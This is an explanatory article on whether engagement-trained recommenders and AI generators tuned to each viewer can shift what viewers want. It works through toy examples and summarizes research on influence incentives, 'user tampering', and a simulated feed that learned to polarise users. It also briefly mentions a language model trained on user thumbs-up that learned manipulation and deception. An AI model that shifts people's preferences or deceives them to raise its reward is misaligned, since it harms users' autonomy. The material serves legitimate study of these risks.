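# Can AI-generated content tuned to each viewer manipulate what viewers want over time?

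## What viewer-tuned generated content is, and what counts as manipulating a preference

Viewer-tuned generated content is text, images or video that an AI system makes for one person and adjusts to that person's reactions. Such a system, called an adaptive generator, combines two older technologies: recommenders, which select and rank existing items (as on the YouTube and TikTok home pages), and generative models, which make new items on request. The worry is that over weeks or months an adaptive generator could change what the viewer wants, in ways the viewer would reject on reflection. Most of the theory behind that worry comes from research on recommenders.

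A viewer called Ruth, for example, watches gardening videos in the evening. From her history, the system infers that she likes gardens, slow narration and clips of about ten minutes. It generates a matching clip in which a soft-voiced man prunes a pear tree. Ruth closes the app after six minutes. The system records this, lowers its estimate of how much she likes pruning, pears or that voice, and makes the next evening's clip about roses.

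A recommender runs almost the same loop, except that it has to pick from a catalogue. However well it has estimated Ruth's tastes, the best it can offer is the closest existing clip, usually made for a larger audience. An adaptive generator can keep the roses and change only the voice, then only the pace, and record what she does each time.

### A small example with numbers

A system's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next output from what it has observed. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) write the policy as a function π that takes everything the system has shown and everything the user has chosen so far, and returns the next list of items to offer. For an adaptive generator, that list may contain a single item generated for that user.

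Training adjusts the policy to increase a number called the reward. On most feeds, the reward is some measure of engagement, meaning observable reactions such as clicks, watch time, likes and return visits. The horizon is how many future steps the training objective counts, and a system that counts only the next step is called myopic. Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train for longer horizons. The system tries an output, records the reward that follows immediately and later, and learns to produce outputs with a higher total more often. Recommenders were traditionally myopic, but Carroll and colleagues describe a growing trend toward using reinforcement learning to optimise long-term engagement, including notable work by YouTube and Meta.

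Suppose the system can make only two kinds of clip for Ruth, gardening clips and prank clips. Every clip lasts ten minutes, and the system's reward is the number of minutes she watches. Ruth watches six minutes of any gardening clip. She watches only four minutes of her first prank clip, but she likes pranks more with each one she sees, and watches three more minutes of the next until she is watching all ten.

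| Horizon (clips counted) | Total minutes, gardening only | Total minutes, pranks only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 12 | 11 |
| 3 | 18 | 21 |
| 10 | 60 | 91 |

Mixing the two kinds of clip never beats the better of the two columns. So a myopic system, or one that looks two clips ahead, shows Ruth gardening forever. For a system that looks three or more clips ahead, the best policy is to show only pranks. Nobody has to program in the fact that tastes can change, because a reinforcement learner that happens to try three pranks in a row will find that the minutes go up.

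The objective contains no term for Ruth's tastes, which is typical. Carroll and colleagues point out that standard engagement metrics assign no value, positive or negative, to preference change. A system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still score well, as long as the user stayed engaged.

The numbers are invented, and the result depends entirely on the assumption that Ruth comes to like pranks more as she watches them. If her prank time stayed at four minutes, the horizon would make no difference. A short horizon also doesn't guarantee that her tastes stay the same. If she had started at seven minutes of pranks instead of four, the myopic system would have shown her pranks from the first evening, and her tastes would still have changed.

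### What a preference is, and why logs cannot show that one has changed

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, describe the word "preference" as "unconscionably vague" because researchers use it for beliefs, moods and personality traits as well as for a ranking of options. They define it as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that brings about a sense of liking or disliking. From here on, "preference" has a similar meaning: what a person likes or would choose at a given time.

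Ruth might watch for the same extra minutes without liking the clips any more than she did before. A clip might have led her to believe that slugs are about to destroy her garden. She might be in a low mood after a miserable week, or she might open the app out of habit when she sits down on the sofa at nine. These differences matter because a good article about slugs could correct the belief but wouldn't change a newly acquired taste for pranks.

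There are two standard ways to find out what someone prefers. Economists call what a person's choices suggest a revealed preference, and what the person says when asked a stated preference. After four evenings of pranks, Ruth's revealed preference is for pranks. If you asked her, she might still say gardening. Neither answer is automatically the right one. Ashton and Franklin note that people are not fully rational, that they misreport what they like, that the wording of a question can sway them, and that behaviour depends on which options are open. The last of these problems is severe on a feed that plays one clip at a time. Ruth's choice was between the prank and closing the app, so her ten minutes reveal nothing about how the prank would have fared against a gardening clip. (People also have preferences about their own preferences, or meta-preferences, such as wishing they did not enjoy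 something.)

Preference drift is any change in a person's preferences over time, whatever its cause. Natural drift is the change that would have happened without the system, and the induced shift is the part the system causes. Suppose Ruth's nephew has been sending her prank videos all month, and her watch time for them would have risen from four minutes to five without the feed. It is now ten minutes. If watch time stands in for preference, her drift is six minutes, of which one is natural drift and five are induced shift.

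The same split works for a richer description of her tastes. Carroll and colleagues represent a user's preferences at time *t* as a list of numbers, $u_t$, and each item of content as a list of the same length, $x_t$. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the value of that item to that user at that moment. Write $u_T^{\pi}$ for the preferences Ruth has at time *T* after living with policy π, and $u_T^{0}$ for the ones she would have had without it. Then

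$$u_T^{\pi} - u_0 = (u_T^{0} - u_0) + (u_T^{\pi} - u_T^{0})$$

where the left side is her drift, the first bracket is the natural drift and the last one is the induced shift.

Nobody ever observes $u_T^{0}$, because Ruth either spent the month with the system or she didn't. As a stand-in, Carroll and colleagues use how preferences would evolve under a recommender that shows items at random. Ashton and Franklin find the reasoning promising but the execution lacking. A month of random videos differs from a month without the app and could shift tastes in its own way.

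The system's own records can't settle whether it changed what a viewer wants. Ruth's log for five evenings shows 6 minutes of gardening, then pranks for 4, 7, 10 and 10 minutes. Watching pranks may have given her a taste for them. Or she may always have enjoyed pranks involving animals and disliked pranks on strangers. Suppose the first prank clip had strangers in it, and the system then tried a dog, then two dogs, and by the fourth evening had found what she already liked. In that case, it would have learned about Ruth without changing her. A third possibility is that the nephew was the cause. All three explanations fit the same five rows and predict ten minutes tomorrow, so collecting more rows of the same kind does not help.

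Ashton and Franklin state that when any algorithm keeps learning from its users, it becomes difficult to know whether the system has learned about the users, the users have changed, or the system has taught them to behave in ways that maximise its objective. Preferences and behaviour also influence each other.

Learning more requires either an intervention or an assumption. The operator could show Ruth the first prank again. If she stops after four minutes, her tastes probably haven't changed. If she watches to the end, they probably have, though boredom with a repeat would make the result harder to interpret. To rule out the nephew as the cause, the operator would have to compare Ruth with similar viewers who were randomly kept off the system.

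The other approach is to assume part of the answer. Carroll and colleagues estimate preference shifts from interaction histories, but they assume the form of the rule that turns a user's preferences into choices is known. Given that rule, if a user starts choosing differently from the same kind of list, that is evidence that their preferences have changed. They also want the histories to come from many different policies, because a model trained on only one policy has to extrapolate to predict the effects of another.

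Adaptive generators probably make all this harder because their logs may not contain the same clip twice. A recommender shows the same item to thousands of people at different points in their viewing histories, so an analyst can at least compare their reactions to it.

### Three accounts of manipulation

An induced shift is not always manipulation. A good gardening course would change Ruth's preferences too, and she would probably thank the teacher. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what else makes a shift manipulative.

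Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold in *Online Manipulation* (2018) that manipulation must be hidden from the person it affects, according to Ashton and Franklin's summary. This condition separates manipulation fairly cleanly from open persuasion, because people can weigh up or resist an influence they can see. Oddly, though, it implies that a company could stop manipulating viewers by explaining its engagement training on the welcome screen, even if Ruth's evenings went on as before. A defender could reply that knowing a feed is tuned is different from seeing how a particular clip is working on you, so the influence is still hidden where it matters. That seems right, but it means that nearly every personalised feed counts as a hidden influence.

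Claire Benn and Seth Lazar, in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* (2022), do not think manipulation requires secrecy. Ashton and Franklin agree, and say a person can be manipulated while knowing about it and understanding how it works. This is plausible, since people can keep scrolling even when they know a feed is designed to make them do so. But something other than secrecy then has to separate manipulation from ordinary influence. Ashton and Franklin suggest that manipulation is a deliberate change of someone's preferences by an outside party, which happens without the person's permission and reduces their autonomy. The requirement that the change be deliberate is hard to apply here, because the company could give Ruth a taste for pranks without anyone there intending to.

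A more technical approach looks at incentives, which can be identified without knowing what anyone intended. Carroll and colleagues argue that systems trained on long-term engagement have incentives to manipulate users as a side effect, and they focus on the incentive to shift users' preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy. An objective has an influence incentive when every best policy under it changes the person's preferences relative to doing nothing. In Ruth's table, where gardening clips don't change her tastes, we can calculate that the objective has an influence incentive at horizons of three or more clips, but not at one or two.

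As a definition of manipulation, however, it includes some cases it shouldn't and misses others. If a language app is rewarded for the hours its pupils spend enjoying French films, its best policy will change what they like. The definition counts that as manipulation, even though the pupils may well have signed up for it. A system could also end every clip on a cliffhanger and keep a viewer up until two in the morning, night after night, without changing her preferences. That looks like manipulation, but the definition doesn't cover it.

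From here on, manipulation means influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement. It can happen in plain view, as Benn and Lazar hold, and with or without an influence incentive, which is a separate property of the training objective. "Exploits a person's judgement" is still vague. One way to test for it is to ask whether the person would approve of the change after informed consideration, which is called reflective endorsement.

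### Which products exist in late 2026

Text chatbots are already adaptive generators, at least within a conversation, because each reply is new and responds to what the user has just written. Apart from a generation system at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, the best-known AI video feeds have ranked generated clips rather than making them for each viewer. Meta's *Introducing Vibes* (2025) announced a feed of AI-generated videos from creators and other users, which launched inside the Meta AI app in September 2025. Users post their clips publicly, and the feed becomes more personalised over time, according to Android Central's *Meta AI app has a new 'Vibes' feed, full of AI-generated videos*. When Dorn (2025) opened the app for *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed*, it played her a breakdancing mouse with 1,000 likes, so the clip had been shown to other people too. eWeek's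 *Meta Tests Standalone ‘Vibes’ App to Compete With OpenAI’s Sora* (2026) reported that Meta was testing a separate Vibes app in February 2026, but it is unclear whether the feed is still running at the end of the year. OpenAI launched a rival app on 30 September 2025, announced in *Sora 2 is here* (2025), and closed it on 26 April 2026. Its feed also ranked users' clips, and OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) lists likes, comments, remixes and, unless the user switched this off, ChatGPT history among the signals it could use. Generating whole shows for one viewer is still a proposal. Yildirim (2026), in *Google Wants to Make AI TV Shows Starring You*, describes a Google patent application, filed in May 2025 and published in November 2026, for a television channel of generated shows with the viewer as the main character. The system would make shows with or without a request, and would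 copy the pacing, narrative structure and aspect ratio of what the viewer watches most. A patent examiner rejected the application, though Google can still amend it or appeal, and a filing does not commit the company to building anything. Yildirim also reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors earlier in 2026 that Meta's apps would soon have an AI able to "even generate great personalized content for you".

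## The view that training for engagement rewards changing the viewer

In the example of Ruth's gardening and prank clips, the best policy over three or more clips was to give her a new taste. Several researchers argue that engagement training creates the same kind of incentive on real feeds. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trace the concern to *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In their summary, Russell worries that a recommender trained by reinforcement learning might choose items partly for their long-term influence on the user, and so change the user's interests and beliefs.

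Some preferences lead to more engagement than others. If a feed can move people towards those preferences, and its training objective counts enough of the later engagement to outweigh any engagement lost in doing so, the highest-scoring policy is to move them, whether or not anyone at the company wants that. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, study this kind of case, in which AI systems might manipulate people "without the intent of the system designers".

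*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) makes a related argument about a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. Suppose Ruth chooses between roses and jazz as if by tossing a coin. No model will predict her choices correctly more than half the time. If she comes to pick pranks nine evenings out of ten, a model that always predicts pranks will be right 90% of the time. So once a system predicts its users about as well as possible, changing them may be the only way left to raise its score.

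### The conspiracy example

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) illustrate the incentive with a user called Bob. At each step, the system can show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing turns him back. They call these two conditions cognitive states, a term that covers beliefs and emotions as well as preferences.

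Bob rates being shown conspiracy content at −100 in his natural state and +100 once he is a conspiracy theorist. We also need to know the value of doing nothing, because influence has to score higher. In a second example, which the paper's appendix describes as mathematically identical to Bob's, doing nothing scores +10 in the original state and −100 in the changed one.

The system's total depends on which Bob does the rating. Under what Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward, it is always the Bob of that moment:

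$$U_{RT} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here *H* is the horizon, $\theta_t$ is Bob's cognitive state at step *t*, $s_t$ is the state of the world outside his head, $a_t$ is what the system does, and $R_{\theta_t}$ is the rating Bob gives in that state. They argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning implicitly maximise this sum, because each click depends on the user's cognitive state at that moment.

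| Horizon (steps counted) | Total from doing nothing | Total from influencing at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Over *H* steps, doing nothing earns 10*H* and constant influence earns 100*H* − 200. Influence therefore pays from the third step. That would still be true if doing nothing were worth zero, though the two policies would then tie at two steps. (Two summary tables in the appendix imply that influence pays at shorter horizons as well, which these values don't support.)

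In a mathematically identical example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She dislikes the nudge at first, but welcomes nudges once she has some energy. The trainer has the same incentive to change Diana as the feed has to change Bob, and many people would be glad of it. Calculating that a system gains by changing someone is therefore not enough to determine whether the change is bad.

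One objection is that Bob's −100 is too mild. If he really dreads spending years as a conspiracy theorist, his first rating should be low enough to reflect all those years, and the system would then never gain by influencing him. Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could raise his own ratings in response, and the two could keep answering each other with more extreme ratings forever. A simpler reply applies to engagement-trained feeds, where the minutes Bob watches of the first clip measure his reaction to that clip and can't fall below zero, however much he would dread the next ten years.

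The incentive can exist even if neither version of the person wants the influence. In another of the paper's examples, the original person rates doing nothing at 5 and influence at 0, while the changed person rates them at 25 and 20. Both would rather the system did nothing. But the changed person rates everything higher, so over ten steps the system gets the highest total rating, 185, by influencing the person nine times and doing nothing at the last step. Doing nothing throughout would total 50. A viewer who becomes lonelier and so watches more of everything might fit this pattern.

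### The long-horizon theorem

Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a person with two possible reward functions, the original $\theta_0$ and the changed $\theta_1$. They assume that there are finitely many situations and actions, that nothing happens by chance, and that the change is permanent and occurs only if the system takes a particular influence action in a situation it can reach.

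Define the long-run average reward of a policy π, starting from situation *s* with a person in state θ, as

$$\bar r(\pi, s, \theta) = \lim_{h \to \infty} \frac{1}{h}\, U_{RT}(\text{first } h \text{ steps})$$

Let $s_0$ be the starting situation, $s_1$ the situation just after the influence action, and $\Pi_0$ the set of policies that never change the person. Suppose that for some policy π and some positive number ε,

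$$\bar r(\pi, s_1, \theta_1) - \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_0} \bar r(\pi', s_0, \theta_0) > \varepsilon$$

If the changed person yields more reward per step in the long run than the original ever could, then every policy that maximises real-time reward over a sufficiently long horizon changes the person.

The proof works because the loss from changing the viewer happens once, while the gain recurs at every later step. Ruth's table shows the same pattern. Pranks eventually bring in four more minutes per clip than gardening does. Her first two pranks fall six and three minutes short of the full ten, a total loss of nine minutes. Nine divided by four is 2.25, so pranks are ahead in total minutes from the third clip.

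Permanence is a strong assumption. The theorem doesn't cover even Bob, because he recovers as soon as the system leaves him alone. Influencing him still increases engagement because the content that maintains his new state is also the content he now likes best. Influence would increase engagement much less if the system had to keep showing viewers clips they dislike to maintain a new taste.

A longer horizon can also remove the incentive to use clickbait, which raises engagement today but makes users trust the recommendations less. Clickbait may therefore be the best choice for a myopic system but a poor one for a system that counts later visits. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. They add that longer horizons might also make it worthwhile for a system to encourage addiction, which takes longer to produce.

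### The path through hidden opinion

Kasirzadeh and Evans locate the incentive with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. Squares stand for the system's decisions, circles for facts about the world and diamonds for rewards. In the simplest diagram of a feed, the system uses the record of past clicks to choose a recommendation. The recommendation and the user's response then change the record, and the reward depends on that change.

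They show what this leaves out with two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. One of them is interested in politics, while the other's friends appear in the cover photos. The system's records of the two are identical, but the politically minded student is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs another circle for the user's hidden opinions, with an arrow from there to later clicks. It also needs an arrow from recommendations to hidden opinions, because what people read can change what interests them. Together the arrows make a path:

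$$A_x \to \theta_{x+1} \to S_{x+2} \to R_{x+1}$$

$A_x$ is the recommendation at step *x*, $\theta_{x+1}$ is the user's hidden opinion afterwards, $S_{x+2}$ is the record of clicks after the next recommendation, and $R_{x+1}$ is the reward for that next recommendation. The path means that the system can affect its later reward by changing the user's opinion. It gains by doing so only if some shift in opinion raises the expected reward, which the diagram alone doesn't show.

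If such a shift raises the reward, Kasirzadeh and Evans say that the system can learn "user tampering". They distinguish this from exploiting user tampering, which a system does if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have led it to recommend if recommendations had no effect on preferences. This definition is useful because it excludes a system that changes people only as a by-product of showing them what they already like.

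Researchers had already proposed fixes for reward tampering, in which a system raises its score by altering the process that computes the score. Kasirzadeh and Evans think a feed that changes its viewers is doing something different. Although the viewers' reactions determine the reward, a click earns one point both before and after a viewer changes. The scoring rule stays the same, and only the likelihood of a click changes.

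The difference matters because several of the fixes require that the hidden quantity the system is supposed to serve doesn't affect what the system observes next. On a feed, the hidden quantity is the user's opinion and the observations are clicks. Opinions affect clicks, and the designers can't remove that link. If they deleted click histories instead, the system couldn't learn which recommendations work.

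Another fix could work in principle. The designers could build a model of what Ruth likes now, and reward the system for the engagement that the model predicts instead of what she actually does. Giving her a taste for pranks would then earn nothing extra. But if Ruth took up politics of her own accord, the system would go on serving roses to a woman who no longer existed. To keep the model up to date, the designers would have to separate her natural drift from the induced shift, which Kasirzadeh and Evans consider an unsolved problem. (The 2024 paper with the Bob example compares eight possible objectives, including one much like this, and finds flaws in all of them.)

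### A simulated feed that learns to polarise

To see whether a learner would find the path, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a feed that recommends 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A simulated user consists of three numbers, the probabilities of clicking on an article from each source. There were five users in training:

| User | Left-wing articles | Centrist articles | Right-wing articles |
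|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

The system earned one point per click. It could observe only how many articles it had shown from each source and how many of those the user had clicked.

The simulation also included a rule for polarisation. Whenever the system showed a left-wing user a right-wing article, the user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles grew by a random factor, up to a ceiling of 75%. Right-wing users reacted to left-wing articles in the same way. The rule had no effect on the centrist.

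The learner used Q-learning, which estimates how much total reward will follow from each action in each situation. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the basic version over the neural-network version common in research on media feeds because the basic version provably converges towards the best policy. They then ran the trained system 10,000 times on each user.

With left-wing users, the system showed centrist and left-wing articles for roughly the first quarter of the run, which helped it identify their leaning. In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them. Then it switched to left-wing articles for the rest of the run. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it mostly showed centrist articles to the centrist user. The same phases appeared with users who were not in its training, such as an "extremely left" one who started with a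 50% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 5% chance for the others.

By a rough calculation, a strong-left user who hadn't changed would click on about 6 of the 15 left-wing articles in the second half, while the same user at the 75% ceiling would click on about 11. Showing right-wing articles for a quarter of the run loses only about two clicks, so changing the user could gain the system about three clicks overall.

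Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learned policy with a simple baseline, which recommends at random for the first ten articles and then sticks with whichever source has the best click rate so far. The baseline reached similar totals. They find this worrying, because the learner kept settling on tampering when they retrained it, even though a much less manipulative policy would have done about as well. But it also suggests that the incentive was weak here, so a small penalty on tampering might have removed it. The comparison is also imperfect, because about three of the ten random articles come from the opposing side, so the baseline accidentally polarised its users a little.

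### How a myopic system can end up changing its users

Krueger and colleagues show that keeping the system myopic, an obvious response to all this, is harder than it sounds. They call any change an algorithm causes in its own inputs "auto-induced distributional shift". A feed can cause such a shift by changing what its users like or by driving some of them away. Driving users away changes nobody's preferences, but it can improve the feed's accuracy just as well.

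They distinguish three things that people often confuse. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and experience, would come to behave that way more often than chance. The learner pursues it if it actually does so. People usually hope that in myopic systems the incentive to change users is present but not revealed.

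To test that hope, Krueger and colleagues built a small game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the program's score by half a point now and raises it by a full point at the next step, so it is an investment, like Ruth's first prank. A program averages zero points per step if it always cooperates and minus a half if it always defects. The training rule counted only the immediate reward, so a myopic program should learn to defect, and with ordinary training the programs almost always did.

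They then added an outer training loop called population-based training, which runs many copies of the program side by side and, every few steps, replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Each copy still learned only from immediate rewards. But a copy that had been cooperating was benefiting from its earlier cooperation when the outer loop compared scores, so it tended to outscore the habitual defectors and get copied. With large populations and frequent comparisons, the programs often ended up cooperating, even though the reward was the same as before.

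An outer loop isn't always necessary. Q-learning on its own ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, even though it too was meant to be myopic. This happened only when Krueger and colleagues chose starting conditions that encouraged cooperation; otherwise the program always learned to defect.

Companies run their own outer loops when they test versions of a feed against each other. A firm that tries two versions for a month and keeps the one that brings more people back is selecting for effects that take a month to appear, even if each version optimizes only for the next clip.

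Ordinary retraining can have a similar effect. Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender that predicts, for each candidate video, how long the user's whole session will last if that video is shown next. The recommender shows the video with the highest prediction, as YouTube's did in 2016. Each choice looks myopic, but the company then retrains the predictor on the new sessions and redeploys it. Each round estimates the long-run value of the current policy and then improves the policy, which is a standard reinforcement learning method. If the predictions are accurate enough, the process converges to the best long-horizon policy. In practice, prediction errors, changing users and filters that add variety would all interfere, and Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the effect of these complications was still unstudied. The process also optimizes only over the period the metric covers,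 so training on session length rewards changing what Ruth wants this evening, but not what she wants next spring.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news feed with ten types of user and ten types of article. They assumed that showing a type of user a topic at the top of the page always increased their interest in it, and that users returned more often when they liked what they saw. They trained a small neural network to predict clicks, both with and without population-based training as an outer loop. With the outer loop, predictions became accurate sooner, and users' interests drifted faster and further. The outer loop also sped up the change in the mix of users, which typically narrowed to a single type after a few hundred steps.

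At the same level of accuracy, the outer loop produced more shift than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%, and it produced less when accuracy was low. The result also required the mix of users to change faster than their interests. A remedy called context swapping rotates learners among copies of the environment, so that a learner that gives up immediate reward doesn't receive the later benefit. It worked well in the small tests but not in the news simulation.

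### From an incentive to a changed viewer

The 2022 work on induced preference shifts used simulated users, so its results don't show that live products manipulate viewers. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, described the work as revealing that certain recommender systems "try to manipulate user preferences, beliefs, mood and psychological state", which could be misread as a finding about live products. The argument applies to a real feed only if changing viewers is rewarded there, the training process finds ways to do it, and real people can be changed in those ways.

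The claim that the incentive exists is the best supported of these. Once the horizon and the payoffs are fixed, whether it exists can be calculated. The payoffs on real feeds are uncertain, since some viewers would leave in annoyance while the system was trying to change them, and others would tire of their new taste. Still, the tastes people arrive with are unlikely to be the ones with the highest payoff among all those a feed could give them. At long horizons, the incentive probably exists for most viewers, though it may often be tiny.

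It is much less clear whether a learner would find the strategy of changing viewers. The political simulation had three possible actions and thirty steps, so the learner could try nearly everything many times. A real feed chooses among millions of items, and the reward for changing Ruth in March might not arrive until June, when the weather, rival apps and her nephew may also have affected her viewing. Krueger and colleagues point out that a learner may fail to pursue an incentive because the problem is too hard or because other ways of improving dominate. However, a system can pool data from millions of viewers instead of learning from Ruth alone. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) also provides some evidence from outside recommenders, describing manipulation that emerged in a language model trained to get a thumbs-up from users. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2024 that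 many empirical questions remained about whether deployed recommenders discover harmful long-term strategies.

We can't learn from the simulations whether real people's preferences would shift, because the designers wrote the rules by which the simulated users change. Kasirzadeh and Evans based their polarisation rule on work by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. That finding supports the direction of the rule's effect but not its size, and in the simulation a strong-left user's click rate can nearly double within 30 articles. Krueger and colleagues based their rule on the illusory truth effect, the tendency to find a claim more believable if one has seen it before. But they only presume that believing a headline makes people want more like it. A change in taste also has to last to raise engagement over months,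 and in both simulations users never drift back on their own.

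## The view that personalised feeds change people little

Sceptics can accept that a feed would gain from changing its viewers but doubt that it can change them much. Unlike simulated users, real people have habits, friends and opinions they have held for decades. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) describes three common misperceptions: that people on average see a lot of problematic content, that algorithms are largely responsible for this, and that social media is a primary cause of problems such as polarisation.

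On this view, the feed mostly reflects the viewer. Ruth gets gardening clips because she likes gardens, and if she came to like pranks, she would find them with or without the feed's help. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) review research on YouTube that points this way. People who watch extremist channels tend to subscribe to them, and views of political videos often come from links on other websites. When researchers gave automated accounts the histories of real users and then switched them to moderate videos, YouTube's recommendations soon stopped reflecting any extremist history. But a subscription doesn't show how the viewer first found the channel, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may have been through a recommendation.

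Attitudes are also hard to change. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) note that information often has small and temporary effects on opinions, and that most people get only a small part of their information from social media.

Finally, viewers can resist or leave, as they may when clickbait has made them distrust a platform. If a feed kept showing Ruth pranks, she might stop using it before she came to like them.

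### A viewer who pulls back

Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, turn the idea of resistance into a model. They describe a person's opinion or taste as a number between −1 and 1. Suppose Ruth starts at 0 and the feed keeps offering prank clips, which sit at 1. Leaving her friends aside for now, her taste at step *k* is

$$x_k = \begin{cases} \alpha x_0 + \beta x_{k-1} + (1-\alpha-\beta)\,u & \text{if she watched the last clip} \\[4pt] \dfrac{\alpha x_0 + \beta x_{k-1}}{\alpha+\beta} & \text{if she skipped it} \end{cases}$$

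Here $x_0$ is her original taste, $x_{k-1}$ is her taste one step earlier and *u* is the position of the clip. The constants α and β set how strongly her original and previous tastes influence her current taste.

With α = 0.4, β = 0.1 and one clip an evening, the first prank clip moves Ruth from 0 to 0.5 and the second to 0.55. Even if she watches one every evening for the rest of her life, she never gets past about 0.56, because her original taste keeps pulling her back. If she then stops, she drops to 0.11 after one evening and 0.02 after two.

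A reactive user in this model watches less when she notices that she has changed. Whenever her taste is at least a tolerance δ from where it began, her chance of watching the next clip falls by a factor of κ, a number greater than one. With δ = 0.3 and κ = 1.25, every prank Ruth watches takes her past the tolerance, so each one cuts her chance of watching the next by a fifth. If she watched everything at first, then after ten pranks she watches only about one in nine of those the feed offers.

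Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that the viewer's chance of watching eventually falls to zero, with probability one, as long as watching every clip would push her beyond the tolerance. If the chance stayed above some fixed level forever, she would repeatedly happen to watch enough clips in a row to cross the tolerance. Each crossing would cut the chance again, so it couldn't stay above that level.

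Without friends' influence, her taste returns to 0. The full model replaces her own recent taste with a weighted average of the tastes of people around her, so her taste may not return to 0. If her nephew and his friends keep watching pranks, her taste ends up somewhere between its original position and theirs, even though she has stopped watching. In a simulation of 10,000 users, the reactive users' tastes ended up close to where social influence alone would have taken them.

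When Ruth pulls back, she misses clips she would have enjoyed. The model gives a weight of λ to the enjoyment of watching and 1 − λ to staying close to her original taste. If every clip is equally enjoyable, her long-run score is λ − 0.56(1 − λ) if she watches everything and zero if she pulls back. Pulling back is therefore better for her only when λ is below about 0.36, so a viewer who mainly wants to be entertained has no reason to resist.

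The model contains no data from people, and its reassuring result depends on an assumption. Ruth's original taste appears in both lines of the equation and never changes, so it always pulls her back. The simulations of polarised readers and drifting news interests had no such pull. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh justify it by appeal to hedonic adaptation, the tendency of people to return to a baseline after a temporary change. That seems reasonable for a mood, but less so for a taste for coffee, which many people acquire and keep.

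Ruth also has to know how far her taste has moved. If her memory of what she used to like shifted along with it, her taste could change a lot without her ever perceiving a change larger than her tolerance. The theorem also covers only a feed that makes the same recommendation forever. When Mollabagher and Naghizadeh simulated a feed that tried new recommendations every few steps, it could find content closer to users' tastes, and the reactive user had less reason to cut back.

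### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Much of the sceptics' evidence comes from experiments that academics ran with Meta researchers around the 2020 US presidential election. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta had no power to block publication.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced the usual feed with one that showed the newest posts first. The experiment had around 40,000 volunteers, according to the Inquirer's *Facebook's algorithm not influencing beliefs, study finds*, and those with the chronological feed spent about half as much time on the platforms as the others. They also saw more political stories and more content flagged as untrustworthy (Stars and Stripes, 2023). Despite these changes in what people saw and how long they stayed, Guess and colleagues found no significant effect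 on political attitudes over three months.

Another of the experiments removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*, these users saw drastically less political news, and clicked and reacted less overall. Again, the change had no substantive effect on polarisation, either in how extreme people's positions were or in how hostile they felt towards the other side.

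Nyhan and colleagues tested the echo chamber idea that people become more extreme because they mostly hear from those who agree with them. For three months, they pushed down all posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning, including posts that weren't about politics. The 23,377 participants included a control group whose feeds they didn't change. Posts from like-minded sources made up 53.7% of what the control group saw (143 posts on an ordinary day) and 36.2% of what the treated group saw (92 posts).

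Nyhan and colleagues then compared the two groups on eight measures, including ideological extremity, belief in claims that suited the person's own party, and affective polarisation, which is dislike of the other party's supporters relative to one's own. None of the differences was statistically significant. Seven of the eight estimates were no larger than 0.03 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 or more. If the answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.12 standard deviations moves someone from the middle to ahead of about 55% of people, and a shift of 0.03 moves them ahead of about 51%.

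The treated users also seemed to keep their existing preferences. They saw fewer like-minded posts but were more likely, by 0.13 standard deviations, to comment on or reshare the ones they saw. Nyhan and colleagues take this as a sign that people seek out congenial material whatever the algorithm does. Another possible explanation is that the posts that survived the demotion were the most appealing, in which case users' interest in like-minded posts needn't have changed.

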